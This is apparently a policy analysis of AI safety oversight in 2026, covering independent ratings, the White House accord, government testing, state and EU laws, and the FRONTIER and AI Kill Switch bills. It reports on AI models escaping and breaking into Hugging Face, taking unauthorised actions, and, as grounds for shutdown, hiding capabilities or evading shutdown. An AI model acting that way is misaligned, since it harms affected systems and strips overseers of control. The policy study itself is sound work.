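Companies could make their decisions much easier to judge by publishing the scores that trigger each threshold before they test a model. Keeping to those scores even when a release was at stake would be good evidence of restraint. If companies often revised the scores after seeing the results, the thresholds would do little more than describe decisions the companies had already made.

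Independent evaluators could also rate the same models, including those the company uses only internally, without knowing the company's ratings. Suppose they disagreed with the company about six models. If honest disagreements were equally likely in either direction, the company would give the lower rating in all six only one time in 64, so that pattern would point to bias. If the company was stricter about half the time, that would be a reason to trust it.

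Ratings alone would not show whether the safeguards work. For that, an outside auditor would need to see:

- how often the company's leaders overruled their safety advisers;
- the test results for cancelled models as well as released ones;
- how often models took unauthorised actions inside the company, and how quickly staff stopped them;
- which promises the company changed, and whether a rival had recently overtaken it.

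The third item needs careful interpretation, because better monitoring will find more incidents even if the models behave no worse. Auditors could correct for this by having a model attempt forbidden actions in a safe copy of the company's systems and measuring what share the monitors catch. If the monitors caught 50% of these one year and 90% the next, recorded incidents could rise from 50 to 90 without any change in the models' behaviour.

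## Are voluntary commitments enough, or are laws needed?

Voluntary commitments are probably enough to get the leading models tested, because the main companies cooperate and testers can start at once. But they are not enough to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model it badly wants to sell, and they don't apply to companies that never signed. The US federal government and Britain rely mostly on voluntary schemes, while the European Union and several US states have passed laws.

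### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The companies agreed to internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the commitments include protections against unintended access to systems, which is what occurred at Hugging Face.

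The accord had no dates until December, when the companies and a White House task force agreed on some:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027**, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

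In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) notes that the pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 31 December and keep its promise without having shown the auditor anything important. President Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, and the White House has considered making the accord legally binding.

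### Government testing by consent

Governments can also test models themselves. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, access to unreleased models, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* (2026). An executive order of 2 June set up a separate scheme covering AI hacking. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) traces the order to Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Mythos, so here a hacking result led fairly directly to government action.

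The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that they also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. Developers can then give the government access to them for up to 30 days before release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order disclaims any power to require a licence or approval.

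The Next Web reports that a White House official said the scheme was complete by the deadline, but the public knows little else about it. The tests and the threshold are classified, and the order doesn't require the government to publish the rest, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. Smaller companies and developers of open-weight models worry that a few dominant firms are shaping rules that will favour their own products, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Fortune also cites reports that the scheme covers only closed models, which would exclude open-weight models even though nobody can recall them after release.

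Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could train on them. But this doesn't justify hiding which models the government has tested or whether it asked for changes. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the scheme has ever made a difference.

Britain's AISI also depends on companies' consent and has no legal power to demand a model or block its release. But it publishes far more, and much of the public evidence about what Mythos, Astra and Kimi can do comes from its tests. Still, the results can arrive late. The public did not learn that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy until two weeks after OpenAI published its safety report on the model.

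### Laws already in force

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* described these terms while SB 53 was still a bill. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put the heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois also has a law on frontier AI, SB 315, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

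The European Union's AI Act is stricter. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Most large developers show that they comply by following a code of practice, which requires them to always assess four risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

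The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. But the Act gives regulators less control over models that a company uses only internally, such as the prototype that helped break into Hugging Face.

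The EU passed the AI Act in 2024, when models were still poor at hacking. Legislators can therefore act on a forecast, at least if they leave the technical detail to a code of practice that experts can revise.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill in the US Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. It also starts from 10^26 operations, and the duties grow with the size of the developer:

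- **Any developer of such a model** would publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- **A large developer** would also publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the framework, and report every three months on the risks of using its models internally. "Large" means revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years.
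- **A very large developer** would also need an evaluator licensed by the department to judge, at least every six months, whether the framework is good enough. The thresholds here are $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of spending.

An auditor who only checked whether OpenAI followed its own policy could have said little about Astra, because OpenAI was still writing the relevant standard when it rated the model. A licensed evaluator could have said that the standard was too weak.

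The Commerce Secretary could also issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use. This would require a present or impending risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A first order could last 45 days. Later ones would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew them. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

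The bill's list of dangers includes cyberattacks that AI carries out without meaningful human oversight. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), co-sponsor Erin Houchin cited the escape of OpenAI's models that week. But the sponsors had circulated a draft in June, so the escape can't have been the original reason for the bill.

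King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for leaving technical standards to licensed evaluators, so that the standards can change as models do. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill overrides state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill is less flexible than King suggests in one respect, because officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

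### The bill Anthropic circulated

In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Its thresholds for harm are much like the FRONTIER Act's, but it would make a model considerably harder to stop. Hashim compares the two:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it |
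| How courts treat the department's view | They overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful | They decide every question "without deference" |
| Evaluators | Need a licence | Can certify themselves |
| State laws on frontier AI | Mostly overridden | Mostly overridden, and states could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk |

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that under the draft bill, evaluators could take payment from the company they assess as long as it did not depend on the result. That rule offers limited protection, because a company could still choose a more lenient evaluator next time. The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the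 developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that it would not have to consider the harm of not issuing one.

Anthropic has some reason to want a court involved, because an export order forced two of its models offline in June. But hearing all the evidence from scratch could take a court weeks, and a hacking agent can do a lot of damage in that time. The FRONTIER Act would let the government act first and require a hearing within 30 days of the company's request. That seems a better compromise, though the company could lose its product for up to 45 days before a court could review the government's evidence.

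Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research. Of all these measures, the provision on automated AI research comes closest to addressing the concern raised by AI's success in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft did not include everything the company wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new. Cimino also promised to revise the wording on state laws. Amodei's November proposals, which include licensed testers and room for stricter state rules, are closer to what the critics wanted.

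### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models, and to report incidents and keep records of them. The Homeland Security Secretary could order a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence.

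Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue, and generally to models that took at least $100 million of computing to develop. Possible grounds for an order include:

- a model hiding its capabilities or evading shutdown;
- a loss of control;
- conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage.

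These harm thresholds are a fifth and a tenth of those in the FRONTIER Act. Fines could reach $20 million a day.

The sponsors' case is about hacking. Their statement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), cites the intrusion and the abilities of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But a kill switch would not have prevented the intrusion, which ended days before OpenAI identified the escape. A kill switch would help if the developer noticed an attack in progress and the model was running only on computers the developer could switch off.

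### After the elections

Neither bill had become law by early December. LegiScan lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democratic control of both houses may help the bills, but President Trump could still veto them.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had also been close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk. If the report is right, one company's objections were enough to delay a bill from senior members of both parties.

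### What should trigger a rule?

The measures differ in what brings a model under them and in who checks the developer's work:

| Measure | What triggers it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company signed | An auditor the company hires |
| June executive order | A classified hacking score | The NSA and other agencies |
| AISI testing | The developer agrees | AISI |
| California and New York laws | 10^26 operations | State officials, using companies' reports |
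| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, or designation | The AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations; imminent risk for an emergency order | Auditors, licensed evaluators and the Commerce Department |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk for a court order | Self-certified evaluators and a federal court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $100 million of computing; an incident for a shutdown order | Homeland Security |

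OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company rated Critical for hacking and released on 3 September, shows how much the choice of trigger matters.

**Training compute** would have brought Astra under the rules earliest, because Astra almost certainly took more than 10^26 operations and a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts. But a compute threshold would have treated GPT-5.6 Sol the same, although Astra broke into AISI's test network Zero Energy and Sol did not. Compute is a good way for a regulator to choose which companies to watch, but a poor basis for deciding which models to hold back. It also doesn't reflect gains from better scaffolding.

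A rule based on **measured capability** would have distinguished between the two models. If OpenAI had given the government the full 30 days, testers would have had Astra from 4 August, three days before the company announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating. Astra would probably have exceeded any sensible threshold for hacking, though outsiders can't confirm this while the threshold is secret. But the rule is only as reliable as the test. Astra did far better on ExploitBench than on OpenAI's newer set of software flaws, so a regulator could have reached different conclusions depending on which it used. Testing can also be dangerous, as the July intrusion showed.

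A rule based only on **incidents** would have triggered action in July, but against Sol and the unreleased prototype, not Astra. Astra is not publicly known to have attacked a real system, and the supply-chain attacks it carried out for AISI were simulated, so the rule would probably have let OpenAI release it without further checks. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would also have changed little in July, because OpenAI disclosed the intrusion two days after identifying the escape. A duty to monitor every test run would have been more useful, since OpenAI has admitted that its monitoring had gaps.

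A law can combine these triggers by using compute to determine which developers must test their models, test results to determine which safeguards they need, and incident reports to identify where the tests or safeguards failed. The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to this, but its evaluators would choose their own tests, and it sets no level of hacking ability that automatically requires stronger safeguards.

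### Speed and expertise

The best argument for voluntary schemes is that they are fast. The companies that signed the accord in September are due to have auditors by the end of December. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have up to 180 days to write the rules for licensing evaluators, and very large developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an evaluator. That could take 18 months. If the trend held at the rates AISI has estimated, the length of hacking task that models can complete would grow about fivefold in that time at the slower rate and fourteenfold at the faster one.

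The emergency powers are an exception because they have no waiting period under the bill. A government could therefore have the power to stop models long before it has a system for choosing which ones.

Voluntary schemes also make it easier to use scarce expertise. Zero Energy took specialists months to build, and AISI can replace it without asking Parliament. If legislators had written a benchmark into law in 2025, the law would probably now require one that every leading model passes. Fixed schedules also go out of date quickly. The FRONTIER Act requires an assessment every six months, but OpenAI produced two models rated Critical within about 11 weeks. The bill does require an extra report within seven days if an evaluator decides an earlier favourable finding no longer holds.

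These are good reasons to let specialists design the tests, but weaker reasons to let companies decide whether to take them, because a law can require companies to give testers access without specifying what the testers do with it.

### Enforcement and equal treatment

A law would probably have changed little for Astra. The FRONTIER Act would let the government require particular safeguards as a condition of a model's release, such as limiting its most advanced hacking functions to vetted users. OpenAI did this without being ordered to. The law would matter more for a company that refused, or for OpenAI if following its own policy meant losing to a rival.

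OpenAI's exception for competition and Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause both show that rivalry affects what companies are willing to promise. Rules that applied to every leading American developer would make competition a weaker excuse for avoiding commitments. The accord doesn't do this, because it has no stated penalty and companies can leave it.

A law can also protect companies from the government. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the June scheme voluntary "in form", but finds that it sets up significant institutions to review models before release. A company that needs government contracts or export licences may not feel free to decline. The Institute for Law & AI argues that improvised action against an AI company without due process is a serious problem, even if the action was justified. The June export order fits that description. Under the FRONTIER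 Act, anyone in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's own procedure. Officials would have to put their reasons in writing and give the company a hearing.

Smaller developers would also benefit, because they could read the thresholds and check whether officials applied them equally. Complying might still be expensive for them, but the bill's most expensive duties apply only to companies with billions in revenue.

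None of this does much about foreign open-weight models that attackers have already downloaded. A law would therefore do more to prevent accidents at American companies and control access to the strongest models than to keep criminals from using slightly older ones.

Congress could get most of the benefit of regulation from a short list of legal duties. Developers of frontier models would have to give approved testers access before release and before extensive internal use, monitor their own agents, report serious incidents, and obey a temporary order to stop. Expert bodies could set and revise everything else, and the existing voluntary schemes could continue while officials wrote the rules.
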